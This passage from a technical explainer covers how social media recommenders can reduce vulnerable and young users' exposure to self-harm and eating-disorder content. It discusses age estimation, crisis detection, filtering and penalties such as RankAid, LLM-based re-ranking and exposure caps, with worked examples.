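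*Tied In on TikTok* (2026) sorts eating-disorder videos into those that encourage the illness, those that describe living with it, and those about recovery. These categories are clearly defined, but similar footage can appear in more than one. A video of a meal might promote an eating disorder or celebrate progress in recovery. A video that criticises harmful posts may repeat their language, and a classifier that relies on words will flag both.

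Health information has the opposite problem, because harmful material can look like advice. Chu and colleagues found that videos encouraging an unhealthy obsession with muscle often pass as ordinary fitness coaching. A classifier strict enough to catch most of these videos would therefore also flag some legitimate coaching.

Peer support can both help and harm the same person. *Collective Voice* (2025), a study of a chatbot built on the experiences of recovered people, cites earlier research in which peer mentoring benefited people with eating disorders but could also cause distress or invite harmful comparisons. Mentoring programmes address these risks with training, clear roles and supervision. A feed delivers similar stories without these safeguards, and engagement-based ranking favours the most gripping ones.

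Park and colleagues use the category "potentially harmful" for posts that may trigger some readers and help others. No single harm score is right for such a post. One solution is to label each item by both topic and stance, such as promoting, describing or recovering. The platform can then filter out videos that promote eating disorders, leave recovery stories in the feed, and still count both towards a limit on long runs of videos about the topic. The stance label will be wrong more often than the topic label, so creators need a way to contest it.

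### How TikTok hid the people it meant to protect

In 2019 Köver and Reuter, journalists at the German site netzpolitik.org, obtained moderation rules that TikTok had written to prevent bullying. Their article, *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*, describes how moderators had to mark videos of people they judged vulnerable to harassment because of a physical or mental condition. Examples in the rules included facial disfigurement, autism and Down syndrome.

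One mark, "Risk 4", made a video visible only in the country where the creator had uploaded it. Another, "Auto R", was for users TikTok considered especially vulnerable, and removed their videos from the "For You" feed after a certain number of views. Moderators had about half a minute to decide, and might have to recognise autism from a 15-second clip. TikTok also kept a list of 24 "special users", which included fat people and many who displayed a rainbow flag.

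One user on the list was Annika, a 21-year-old kindergarten worker who posted dance videos. She had received hateful comments, but said that her followers, who saw her as a role model, had made her stronger. She learned from the journalists that she was listed. The Guardian's *TikTok admits censoring certain users' videos to stop bullying* (2019) reported the company's admission. TikTok told netzpolitik.org that it had meant the approach to be temporary and had realised it was wrong, although the rules were in force until at least September 2019.

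TikTok's rules limited the reach of likely bullying victims but not of the bullies. TikTok also kept the rules secret, so creators could not object. A harm classifier could unintentionally restrict the people it is meant to protect, too. If the harmful examples in its training data often show scars or very thin bodies, it may limit the reach of videos in which survivors talk about their recovery. Engineers can check for this by taking videos that reviewers consider harmless and comparing how often the system limits them for different groups of creators. Telling creators about a limit and letting them appeal would catch some of the remaining errors.

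### Finding out who is a minor

The easiest way to learn a user's age is to ask, but a child can lie, and the error persists as the child grows up. If a ten-year-old claims to be 13 to open an account, the platform will list them as 18 when they are 15.

Age verification checks an identity document or another reliable record. It is the most accurate method, but many teenagers have no document to show, and many adults do not want to hand one over to watch videos. Age estimation needs no document because it guesses age from a face or from behaviour. It is most likely to misclassify users near the age cutoff, because a face looks much the same the day before and the day after a birthday.

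Platforms can allow for errors in age estimates around 18 by adding a safety margin. Regula, a company that sells identity checks, describes the common "Challenge 25" rule: anyone whose estimated age is 25 or over passes, and everyone else needs a second check, such as a document. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests how often under-age people pass the first step. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reports that rates in the first round, in 2024, ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% on one set of photographs. The trade publication's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the best algorithm had reached 1.7% by May 2026. The safety margin also means that most 19-year-olds have to show a document.

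Age estimation is much less accurate around 13. In October 2024 the leading algorithm for this age range, from the British company Yoti, correctly placed only 57% of children aged 13 to 16 in that group, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. It also placed 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12 in the older group. The progress at 18 suggests that newer algorithms do better here too.

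The same algorithm's average error of 1.88 years gives a rough figure for an age limit of 16. If its estimates follow a normal curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is about 2.4 years, and about a third of children who have just turned 15 would pass as 16. A seven-year margin would stop nearly all of them, but it would also send almost every real 16-year-old for a document check.

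Teenagers' ages may be harder to estimate in practice than in these tests. NIST's *innovatrics_003* (2026), a results page for one algorithm, lists visa applications, police mugshots, immigration interviews and border crossings as the main sources of photographs. None of these resembles a selfie taken by a 15-year-old trying to look older. NIST also reports errors by sex and region of birth, because a good average can hide a group whose teenagers are often mistaken for adults.

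Mistakes about age do less damage if the platform treats people as minors until it has good evidence that they are adults, as in Ofcom's code. If the software then mistakes an adult for a 17-year-old, they get a more cautious feed until they prove their age. The opposite mistake removes a 17-year-old's protection altogether, usually without anyone noticing.

### Designing for children once the age is known

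A platform that knows a user is 13 still does not know what would suit them. Ungruh (2025), in *Are Recommender Systems Serving Children?*, reports that children's tastes in music, films and books differ from those of the young adults who dominate the data. Recommenders generally served children well where children liked popular items, and less well elsewhere. A children's feed that falls back on popular videos for safety would therefore serve many children with unusual interests poorly, and they might then look for a less protected account.

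Strict filtering can also exclude too much. Ungruh and colleagues examined song lyrics and found expressions that someone could consider unsuitable for certain children in almost every song. A filter that removed all these songs would leave hardly any music. Ungruh concludes that suitability depends on a child's age, culture and experience, and proposes that recommenders account for these differences as well as check content. A practical first step would be separate settings for younger and older teenagers.

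Researchers have little data for testing such designs. MovieLens-1M, a standard set of film ratings, contains only 222 users under 18 and does not give their exact ages. Experiments on children raise ethical problems, so Ungruh relies mainly on existing data and simulations.

### Recognising a crisis

A platform has to estimate vulnerability scores from what people write, search for and watch. Research on protective ranking can skip this step by assuming that another system supplies the score, as *First, do no harm* (Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) does.

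What users write is the most direct evidence that they are in crisis. *Triaging Casual From Critical* (Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues, 2026) analysed private Instagram messages donated by people aged 13 to 21. A small language model recognised language about self-harm or suicide with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 89% when the model had to separate personal disclosures from talk about other people and from exaggerations such as "This homework is killing me!" Giving the model more of the conversation raised accuracy to 91%.

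The second task is the one that matters for a vulnerability score, but its difficulty is hard to judge because the paper is inconsistent. Of the 2,019 conversation segments, 1,262 are described as personal disclosures in the text, but the same 1,262 are listed as exaggerations in a table. If the table is right, most of the segments were not serious.

Models can also confuse general distress with suicidal language. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on a few samples of teenagers' typing. Without labelled examples, the model could not reliably tell signs of depression or anxiety from language about suicide.

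Searches are even more ambiguous, because a student writing an essay, a worried friend and a person in danger may all type the same words. Viewing history is also hard to interpret, because the platform chose most of the videos. If a ranking fills someone's feed with despairing videos and a detector then flags that person as despairing, the result partly reflects the ranking.

The strongest evidence on predicting suicide and self-harm comes from medicine. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies that compared predictions with later suicides or hospital-treated self-harm. Sensitivity, the share of people with the outcome whom the algorithms flagged, ranged from 45% to 82%. Specificity, the share of people without the outcome whom they did not flag, ranged from 91% to 95%. Most studies used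 health records, so the figures may not carry over to a platform, which has less data on diagnoses and more on recent behaviour.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a detector near the top of those ranges would mostly flag people who are not in crisis. If a platform has a million users and 1 in 1,000 is in crisis, a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would flag 800 people who are in crisis and 49,950 who are not.

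| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Not in crisis | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,750 | 949,250 | 1,000,000 |

Only 800 of the 50,750 flagged people, or 1.6%, are in crisis. The detector wrongly flags just 5% of the people who are not in crisis, but that group is so large that the false positives far outnumber the correct flags.

A stricter threshold has limited benefit. If it raised specificity to 99.5% and lowered sensitivity to 50%, the platform would flag 5,495 people, of whom 500 (9%) would be in crisis. It would also miss 500 people in crisis instead of 200.

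Spittal and colleagues show that the share of flagged people who have the predicted outcome depends strongly on who is screened. They calculated that if an algorithm's flag multiplies the odds of the outcome by ten, 0.1% of flagged people in the general population would die by suicide within a year. Among people who had just left hospital after harming themselves, 66% of those flagged would harm themselves again. They conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

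Changing a feed is a much smaller step than allocating treatment. The 50,750 flagged users are 5% of the total and include 80% of those in crisis, so a slightly tighter limit on sad videos for this group could be worthwhile. The same flag would be a very bad reason to send the police to someone's home. Because the flag misses 200 people in crisis, the platform should not relax any protection for unflagged users.

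The more often the detector runs, the more users it will falsely flag. If it checked everyone daily with a 5% false positive rate and independent errors, 79% of users who were never in crisis would be flagged at least once within 30 days (1 − 0.95³⁰). In reality, the errors would cluster around certain users, so fewer people would be falsely flagged, but some of them would be flagged repeatedly.

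### The privacy cost

A vulnerability score is a guess about someone's mental health, often made without their knowledge. It could reach an advertiser, an employer or a parent through a leak or a later change of policy. Even a score that stays private may do harm if people stop searching for help because they know about it. The young people in the Instagram study chose to donate their messages, but a platform that scanned every user's messages would not have that permission.

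The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health data, including mental health data, unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection covers sensitive facts that someone could infer from other data. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it added that the information need not be correct, so a platform can't avoid the rule by arguing that its scores are unreliable.

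The most obvious exception is explicit consent. Where a service relies on consent, children under 16 generally need a parent's approval, though countries may lower the age to 13. A teenager might then have to tell a parent about the distress they are hiding. Another exception covers a person's vital interests, but only if they are physically or legally incapable of consenting. A third allows processing that has a basis in law and serves a substantial public interest. Platforms could argue that the DSA's duty to reduce risks to mental well-being provides that legal basis, but the argument is uncertain because the DSA doesn't expressly require them to infer anyone's mental health.

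A platform that estimates users' vulnerability can reduce the risk of misuse by calculating the score on the user's phone, deleting it within days and not using it for advertising. These measures don't by themselves make the processing lawful.

### Protection without a diagnosis

The simplest alternative is to protect everyone by default. In the example, this reaches all 1,000 people in crisis, including the 200 whom the detector misses, and requires no sensitive data. For sad videos, the default has to be a limit on quantity instead of a filter. A limit of five a day would affect only the people who see the most, not someone who sees three a week.

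A platform can also count how many videos on a sensitive topic a person has recently watched and show fewer as the count rises, without judging why they watched them. This protects both people in crisis and researchers, but all the labelling errors described above still affect it. It may also raise a weaker form of the GDPR problem, since a long record of videos about depression can reveal something about a person's health, though a count that expires after a few days reveals less.

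The third option is to let users ask for protection. A request such as "fewer videos about dieting" is an explicit signal and gives the platform a chance to obtain explicit consent. But people may not ask when they most need to, especially if they feel drawn to the material. A person could set a limit in advance, while they are well, and the platform could tighten it immediately on request but wait a day before loosening it.

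A platform can combine these options by setting a default limit for everyone, tightening it based on recent viewing, and letting users tighten it further. Where a crisis detector is lawful, the platform can then use it only to decide when to offer a helpline, so a false alarm takes a few seconds of the user's time.

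## Filtering and demoting harmful items

A platform can use items' harm scores in two simple ways. A filter keeps an item out of a user's recommendations. A penalty subtracts from an item's relevance score based on its harm score, so the item moves down the list but can still appear.

### When to use each

Instagram filters some material that breaks no rules. In an article for Lawfare, members of Instagram's policy staff explain that the platform makes certain posts, such as sensationalist or misleading ones, ineligible for recommendation "regardless of how much engagement they attract". The main strength of a filter is that high predicted engagement can't override it. A video romanticising self-harm stays out of a teenager's feed even if the model predicts that the teenager will almost certainly watch it.

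Filtering requires a sharp cut-off, but harm scores are too imprecise to support one. With a cut-off of 0.6, a video scored 0.59 stays and one scored 0.61 is removed, although specialists' scores for the same video often differ by far more than 0.02. A penalty of 0.4 times the harm score would lower the second video's ranking score by only 0.008 more than the first's, so labelling mistakes do less damage.

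Meta says in a public account of demotion, updated in July 2025, that how far it demotes a post can depend on its classifiers' confidence and on how often the poster has broken the rules before. Facebook also personalises demotion for posts that come close to breaking a rule. Counting past violations makes sense for spammers, but it could penalise people in recovery whose older posts broke the rules on self-harm.

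Filtering is better when a single viewing could do serious harm and the user loses little by missing the item, which is often true for minors. A ranking penalty suits milder or more ambiguous material.

*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide for researchers who run experiments on feeds, points out that the effect of filtering or demotion also depends on what the user sees instead. Suppose 300 of a user's 500 candidate videos are about despair. A filter at the re-ranking stage leaves 200 videos, which may not include much the user likes. A filter at the candidate stage lets the system fetch 300 replacements. A penalty moves the 300 videos to the bottom of the list, where a user who scrolls far enough will reach them.

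### How RankAid adjusts a score

Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues designed RankAid, a re-ranking formula for users who may be suicidal. It takes the relevance scores from any existing model and adjusts them:

new score = max(0, relevance − α × v × ρ + β × v × τ)

Here v is the user's vulnerability score and ρ (rho) is the item's harm score. The item's therapeutic value, τ (tau), runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how much the item could comfort someone or distract them from distress. The weights α and β set the strength of the penalty and the boost, respectively, and the max keeps scores from falling below zero.

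Because v multiplies both adjustments, the formula leaves a stable user's feed alone and changes it more as a crisis deepens. The adjustments have separate weights, so a platform can set β to zero and penalise harmful items heavily without promoting anything. But a person whose crisis goes undetected has a v near zero and gets almost no protection. A platform could set a minimum for v, such as 0.5 for every minor, regardless of its crisis detector's output.

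Suppose a user in the deepest crisis (v = 1) has two candidate videos, and the platform uses RankAid's starting weights of α = β = 0.2. The first video's new score is 0.95 − 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.85. The last column shows the result of doubling α.

| Video | Relevance | ρ | τ | Score, α = 0.2 | Score, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone talking about despair | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
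| A comforting story | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

With the starting weights, the video about despair still ranks first even though v is at its maximum, but doubling α reverses the order.

### Why a penalty guarantees nothing

The comforting story can outrank the other video only if the adjustments add up to more than that video's lead in relevance, which is 0.25 in the example. The difference in penalties contributes 0.12 and the difference in boosts another 0.12, for a total of 0.24, so the other video still ranks slightly higher.

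With the harm penalty and the therapeutic bonus both weighted at 0.2, the adjustments can close a score gap of at most 0.40, and only between the most harmful possible item and the most therapeutic one. A harmful item with a larger lead still ranks higher. Rabbit holes create such leads, so a fixed penalty becomes less effective as the user gets drawn in.

A platform could raise α until harmful items always rank below safer ones. Relevance runs from 0 to 1, so putting every item with a ρ of 0.7 below every item with a ρ of 0.1 requires α × 0.6 to be at least 1, or an α of about 1.67 when v = 1 and there are no boosts. With α = 1 and no boost, the video about despair still scores 0.25, although Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues consider weights between 0 and 1 sufficient to neutralise any item. At that setting, an item scores zero only if its ρ is at least as high as its relevance.

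With very large weights, the max also creates ties between videos that should be ranked differently. At α = 1.67, the video about despair and a nearly harmless video with a relevance of 0.15 and a ρ of 0.1 would both score below zero, so the formula sets both to zero. Removing the max solves this, since software can sort negative numbers.

Even then, a penalty only changes the order. If all the candidates have a ρ of 0.7, they all lose the same amount, and the user gets the same despairing videos in the same order. Methods from research on fair ranking can calculate the penalty needed to meet a limit on exposure. A simpler safeguard is to combine filtering with penalties, for example by removing items with a ρ of 0.6 or more whenever v is at least 0.5 and penalising the rest.

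The filter's guarantee covers only items the platform has labelled correctly. A filter based on Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels, for instance, would have let through nearly half of the harmful TikTok videos in Saffari and Pierri's test.

### The film simulation

Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues tested RankAid on the MovieLens 1M film ratings because no public dataset combines what people watch with their clinical diagnoses. They trained a standard neural recommender on 80% of the ratings and kept the other 20% to measure accuracy.

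The language model Qwen 3.5 gave each film a ρ score, a τ score and a label, based on the film's title, genres and synopsis. It was prompted to act as a clinical psychologist who specialises in how media affect people in crisis. Of the 3,882 films, it labelled 18% harmful, 34% neutral and 48% therapeutic. *Toy Story* received a ρ of 0.05 and a τ of 0.85, while the thriller *Copycat* received 0.70 and 0.30.

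The researchers then raised v from 0 to 1 in steps, with both weights at 0.2, and examined each user's top ten films.

| v | NDCG | Harmful share of top ten | Therapeutic share of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.220 | 9.2% | 53.2% |
| 0.56 | 0.162 | 0% | 93.8% |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0% | 97.0% |

Without RankAid, the recommender's accuracy (NDCG) stayed at 0.220 and the harmful share at 9.2% throughout. With it, the harmful films were gone by v = 0.56, where NDCG had fallen by 26%. At v = 1 NDCG had fallen by 32%, which is too much to call "slight", as Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues do. Their better argument is that the loss is a deliberate sacrifice to protect someone in crisis, although anyone a detector flags by mistake would bear the same loss.

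The harmful films were easy to displace. Based on the average scores for harmful and therapeutic films, RankAid at v = 0.56 moved a typical harmful film down by only about 0.12 relative to a typical therapeutic one. That was enough to remove harmful films from the top ten, so they can't have been far ahead. With thousands of films available, the recommender probably had a well-scored alternative nearly every time. A short-video app may not have such alternatives after a week of adapting to a user who watches videos about despair.

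The paper's full title promises to break "suicidogenic echo chambers", but its simulation did not contain any. Harmful films made up 18% of the catalogue and only 9.2% of the ordinary recommendations, so the recommender was already showing fewer of them than random selection would have. The simulated users also never reacted to what they saw. The researchers raised v themselves while the relevance scores stayed fixed, which leaves out the feedback that produces a rabbit hole. (Penalties that work at first can also fail later as a user's tastes change.)

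The zero in the table also depends on Qwen's labels being right. RankAid used Qwen's scores to move the films, and the researchers used Qwen's labels to count the harmful ones that remained. If Qwen had mistaken a devastating film for a comforting one, RankAid would have promoted it and the researchers would not have counted it as harmful. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues do not report having people check the labels.

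The simulation shows that the formula can clear labelled items from a list at a moderate setting, but it involved no patients and assumed that the platform already knew each user's vulnerability. It also measured accuracy using ratings that people had given in ordinary life, which may be a poor guide to what they would want to watch in a crisis.

### Promoting supportive content

RankAid's headline results combine the loss from demoting harmful films with the loss from promoting therapeutic ones. The shares in the table make it possible to estimate how much each contributed.

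| Films in an average top ten | v = 0 | v = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Neutral | 3.8 | 0.3 | −3.5 |
| Therapeutic | 5.3 | 9.7 | +4.4 |

(The table assumes that the films counted as therapeutic are those labeled therapeutic.) About four-fifths of the films that disappeared were neutral. The penalty contributed to this, since Qwen gave neutral films somewhat higher harm scores than therapeutic ones. But judging by the average scores, the boost did twice as much as the penalty to lift a typical therapeutic film above a typical neutral one. Most of the lost accuracy therefore probably came from promoting therapeutic films, and penalizing harmful ones alone may lose much less accuracy than the 32% suggests. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues varied α and β separately and concluded that small weights are enough to suppress harmful films, but their results table has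 no row for β = 0, which would have shown how much accuracy is lost with the penalty alone.

The boost can also outweigh the penalty. When their weights, α and β, are equal, the formula raises the ranking score of any item whose therapeutic score (τ) exceeds its harm score (ρ), however harmful the item is. A recovery story that includes distressing detail might have a ρ of 0.8 and a τ of 0.9, and RankAid would raise its ranking score by 0.02 for a user in the deepest crisis. Such combinations are likely because the labelling prompt classes "deep emotional validation" as therapeutic and films about severe trauma as risky, and many films fit both descriptions. A platform can avoid this by boosting only items with a low harm score.

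The simulation counted therapeutic films but did not measure anybody's mood, so it does not show whether promoting them helps anyone. The prompt counts lighthearted comedy as therapeutic, but a person in despair may find a feed of almost entirely cheerful videos alienating. Well-meant changes to a ranking can have unwelcome effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users to try to reduce polarisation, and reports of negative experiences rose.

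A more modest approach is to reserve one place in every ten for a supportive item. Suppose all ten items in a list have a relevance of 0.70, and the platform replaces the fifth with a supportive video whose relevance is 0.30. The fifth position has an exposure of 0.39, so DCG falls by 0.40 × 0.39 = 0.16, from 3.18 to 3.03, and NDCG falls by about 5%. The user still gets a feed they recognise, and the platform can compare the reserved place with an ordinary one to see whether people welcome the supportive item.

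### Penalties based on complaints

Platforms have also based penalties on predictions of what each user will object to. *Detecting and Limiting Negative User Experiences in Social Media Platforms* (Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's work on this. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) cites it as an example of a personalised model whose predictions of negative experiences feed into the recommender. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues object that social networks usually add such limits afterwards instead of building them into the model. The objection is partly fair, but RankAid also works on scores another model has already produced.

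*USM* describes a similar system at TikTok. The app shows some users a survey in their feed that asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok. Those who answer "no" or "only for 18+" then choose a reason, such as sexual, violent or hateful content. From these answers, a model learns to predict how likely a given user is to make each complaint about a given video. TikTok adds the predictions to the ranking score:

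score = w₁ × P(complaint 1) + w₂ × P(complaint 2) + … + terms for likes, follows and so on

With negative weights, the complaint terms act as penalties. Yu and colleagues do not give the weights.

Survey answers come mostly from people who like answering surveys, so the raw results can mislead. Suppose TikTok shows a survey to 500 keen users, 40% of whom answer, and 500 reluctant users, 10% of whom answer. Of those who answer, 10% of the keen users and 30% of the reluctant ones complain.

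| | Answers | Complaints | Weight per answer | Weighted answers | Weighted complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 200 | 20 | 2.5 | 500 | 50 |
| Reluctant | 50 | 15 | 10 | 500 | 150 |
| Total | 250 | 35 | | 1,000 | 200 |

The raw complaint rate is 35 out of 250, or 14%. To correct it, the researchers use a second model to estimate the probability that each user would answer, then weight each answer by one divided by that probability. The weighted rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. The correction works only if the reluctant users who answer resemble those who don't.

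After TikTok launched the system, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and survey complaints about inappropriate videos by 2.06%. These effects are small next to RankAid's drop to zero, but they were measured on a live platform. There was no sign that users left as a result. One improvement to the model, tested separately, reduced dislikes by 0.81% and increased long-term retention by 0.01%.

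But people in crisis who are absorbed in videos about despair probably report few of them, so a model personalised on predicted complaints may penalise those videos least for the users who most need them demoted. RankAid's v has the opposite effect. A platform that uses both could let a user's predicted complaints increase a penalty but never reduce it below the level set by the item's harm score.

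Surveys can also help select candidates before the final ranking. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on survey answers that estimates whether a video matches a user's true interests. Facebook uses its predictions both to find candidates and in the final ranking formula. A similar model that predicts distress could help find better alternatives to harmful videos, which would make any later penalty more effective.

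### Comparing posts with a language model

All these methods score each item separately. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (Oak, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to compare items two at a time. For each pair, the model outputs which text is more harmful, or that neither is. The more harmful one gets a point, and the program then sorts the list from fewest points to most.

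Their main test used YouTube videos from the collection behind *MetaHarm*, labelled for six kinds of harm. They drew 100 random lists of 20 videos for each of five levels of harmful content, from 10% to 50%. They used two commercial classifiers as baselines, OpenAI's moderation tool and Google's Perspective, which detects toxic comments.

To compare lists, the researchers devised a measure that runs from 0, with all the harmful videos first, to 1, with all of them last. Each position counts half as much as the one above it. In a list of four videos, one of them harmful, the measure is 0 if the harmful video comes first, 0.57 if second, 0.86 if third and 1 if last.

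| Ranking | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original random order | 0.874 | 0.710 | 0.487 |
| Perspective | 0.907 | 0.738 | 0.528 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 0.898 | 0.760 | 0.547 |
| GPT-3.5, no definition of harm | 0.933 | 0.842 | 0.705 |
| GPT-3.5, with a definition | 0.953 | 0.850 | 0.737 |
| GPT-3.5, with examples | 0.944 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was old by 2025, beat both classifiers at every level, with the largest lead where harmful videos were most common. Perspective was at a disadvantage because it is designed to detect toxicity, and the six categories include clickbait and gambling. On a separate set of comments labelled for toxicity, Perspective scored 0.990 and GPT-3.5 scored at best 0.982, although Oak and colleagues suspect that Perspective had been trained on those comments.

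A ranking can score high on this measure and still expose users to many harmful videos. In the lists with 30% harmful videos, GPT-3.5 with examples scored 0.864, but the first harmful video would still appear at about position five on average, compared with about position three in the original order and position 15 in a perfect order. The measure also halves the weight at each step, so the tenth position counts for almost nothing, whereas the standard exposure formula gives it a weight of 0.29. Even 0.29 is probably too low for someone who watches 200 videos in a sitting.

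The method ignores relevance, so it works like a penalty large enough to outweigh any amount of predicted engagement. Oak and colleagues did not measure what users lose as a result. They also combined all six kinds of harm, only one of which includes self-injury and eating disorders, so the results do not show how well the method handles that material.

Asking a language model to compare every pair of items in both orders takes 380 queries for a list of 20 and about 250,000 for a set of 500 candidates. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues avoid this by having the model score each film once, in advance, and doing the rest with simple arithmetic.

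The results also varied with the model and the wording of the prompt. Adding a definition of harm helped GPT-3.5 on the lists with 30% harmful videos, but it lowered the score of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 0.783 to 0.742. Llama2-13B fell from 0.742 to 0.631, which is worse than the random order. Newer models follow instructions far better, but a platform still has to test each prompt on the model it will use.

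### When a language model makes things worse

Language models can also re-rank a feed to suit the user's interests, and a platform that does this may increase harmful exposure without meaning to. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, tested this with political videos on YouTube. (Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi also worked on the TikTok experiment with mental-health videos.)

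The researchers started from the viewing histories of 97 American adults, which the audience-measurement company Nielsen had recorded in 2021 and 2022. Automated accounts had replayed these histories and saved up to 30 videos that YouTube recommended after each one. This produced 9,848 short sessions with a good deal of political content. The researchers then asked GPT-4o mini to reorder the recommendations, using summaries of the recent history and of the recommended videos.

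Under one prompt, the model had only to match the user's history well. Under the other, it also had to cover a wider range of topics and views and demote conspiratorial or extreme videos, which the researchers call "problematic".

| Ranking | Problematic share of top five | Problematic share of top ten | Accuracy in predicting the next video |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
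| Plain prompt | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Changed prompt | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The shares give more weight to higher positions. The last column is the probability that the recommendation most similar to what the person watched next ranks higher than another video from the list, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

The plain prompt raised the share of problematic items in the top five by about 70%, and the changed prompt cut it to half of YouTube's level. In a revised version of the study, the changed prompt reduced problematic exposure with all three language models tested, with the same wording for each.

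The safer prompt lost most of the improvement in prediction but still did about as well as YouTube's own order. Ghasemian and colleagues therefore argue that using it means losing only the extra personalisation that a language model can provide. This comparison is fair for a platform deciding whether to add such a step, but a platform that already uses the plain prompt would lose most of the improvement by switching.

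The plain prompt contained no request for extreme videos. According to the researchers, the model matched the language of what the person had already watched, which for some people included conspiratorial language. A simpler method, which ranked videos by how similar their text was to the history, favoured problematic videos even more strongly in right-leaning sessions. The problem therefore comes from matching a history closely, so a better matching model could make it worse.

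The figures are less certain than the large differences suggest. GPT-4o mini both ranked the videos and decided which were problematic, so the same mistakes could affect both steps. Two people who labelled a sample agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.44).

The same mechanism could easily apply to self-harm, although none of the videos was chosen for its relevance to that subject. If someone's last ten videos were about despair, a model instructed to match their history is likely to choose an eleventh. An instruction to demote such videos is a penalty written in words, with no α, so engineers cannot calculate how large a lead it will overcome. Its strength may also change whenever the platform updates the model. For material that a user must not see, the platform should run an ordinary filter on the finished list.

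## Capping harmful exposure with methods from fairness research

With an exposure cap, a platform sets the most exposure that harmful items may receive in a user's list, and software finds the ranking that gives up the least relevance within that limit. With a penalty, the platform instead chooses how strongly to push harmful items down and then finds out how much exposure they still get. Most of the methods for capping exposure come from fair ranking, where researchers developed them to give job applicants, sellers and musicians a fair share of attention.

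### Ranking as a linear programme

Ten items have 3.6 million possible orders, and 500 items have far too many to check. Singh and Joachims get around this by calculating probabilities instead of choosing one order. Their unknowns are P(i, j), the probability that item i takes position j, which fill a square table with one row per item and one column per position. Every row sums to one because each item must go somewhere, and every column sums to one because each position holds one item. If uᵢ is an item's relevance and vⱼ the exposure of a position, the programme maximises

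utility = sum over all i and j of uᵢ × P(i, j) × vⱼ

This is the average DCG of the lists that users will see. The utility and the rules are sums of the unknowns, each multiplied by a fixed number, so this is a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly. With 500 candidates there are 250,000 unknowns.

Without added rules, the solution ranks people by relevance. Singh and Joachims required equal average exposure for the men and women among their job applicants. The best solution mixed two orders, and DCG fell by only 0.4%. The same rule can lower DCG much more. If the women's relevance were close to zero, the programme would still return the same mixture, and about half the people on the list would be unsuitable.

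The solution is a table of probabilities, which the platform must turn into a list to show a user. Any such table is a weighted average of ordinary rankings, by a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann. To find these rankings, software picks one that uses only entries above zero, gives it as much weight as the table allows, subtracts the weighted ranking from the table and repeats until nothing is left. The platform then draws one of the rankings at random, using the weights as probabilities.

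To protect the viewer, an engineer replaces the fairness rule with a cap:

sum over all i and j of hᵢ × P(i, j) × vⱼ ≤ B

Here hᵢ is the item's harm score and B is the maximum harmful exposure allowed for the user. The rule is still linear, so the same software can solve it. A platform can add a separate cap for each topic, such as sadness or dieting, and use different harm scores for different viewers. *SafeScreen* (2026), which proposes a way to screen videos for vulnerable people, argues for individual assessment because a video that calms one person may disturb another with the same diagnosis.

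The cap applies to total harm, so ten items with a harm score of 0.1 can count as much towards it as one item with a score of 1. This suits material that is harmful in large amounts. Material that is dangerous in a single viewing still needs to be filtered out before the programme runs.

### A four-item example

A platform has four candidate items for a list with three positions, which have exposures of 1, 0.631 and 0.5. Item A has a harm score of 1, and the others are harmless. The relevance scores are 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.6 for C and 0.5 for D.

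| List | Utility | Harmful exposure | Loss of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.705 | 1 | – |
| B, A, C | 1.668 | 0.631 | 2.2% |
| B, C, A | 1.629 | 0.5 | 4.5% |
| B, C, D | 1.429 | 0 | 16% |

With a cap of 0.5, the best solution is BCA. A cap of 0.25 is harder, because A receives at least 0.5 in any list that includes it. The linear programme solves this by mixing lists. A fourth position with zero exposure, for the item left out, keeps the table square. (Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke (2022), in *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation*, extend the method to short lists more generally.)

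| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This table is equivalent to showing BCA half the time and BCD the other half. Average harmful exposure is 0.25 and average utility is 1.529, a loss of 10%. Showing ABC a quarter of the time and BCD otherwise would also meet the cap, but average utility would be only 1.498.

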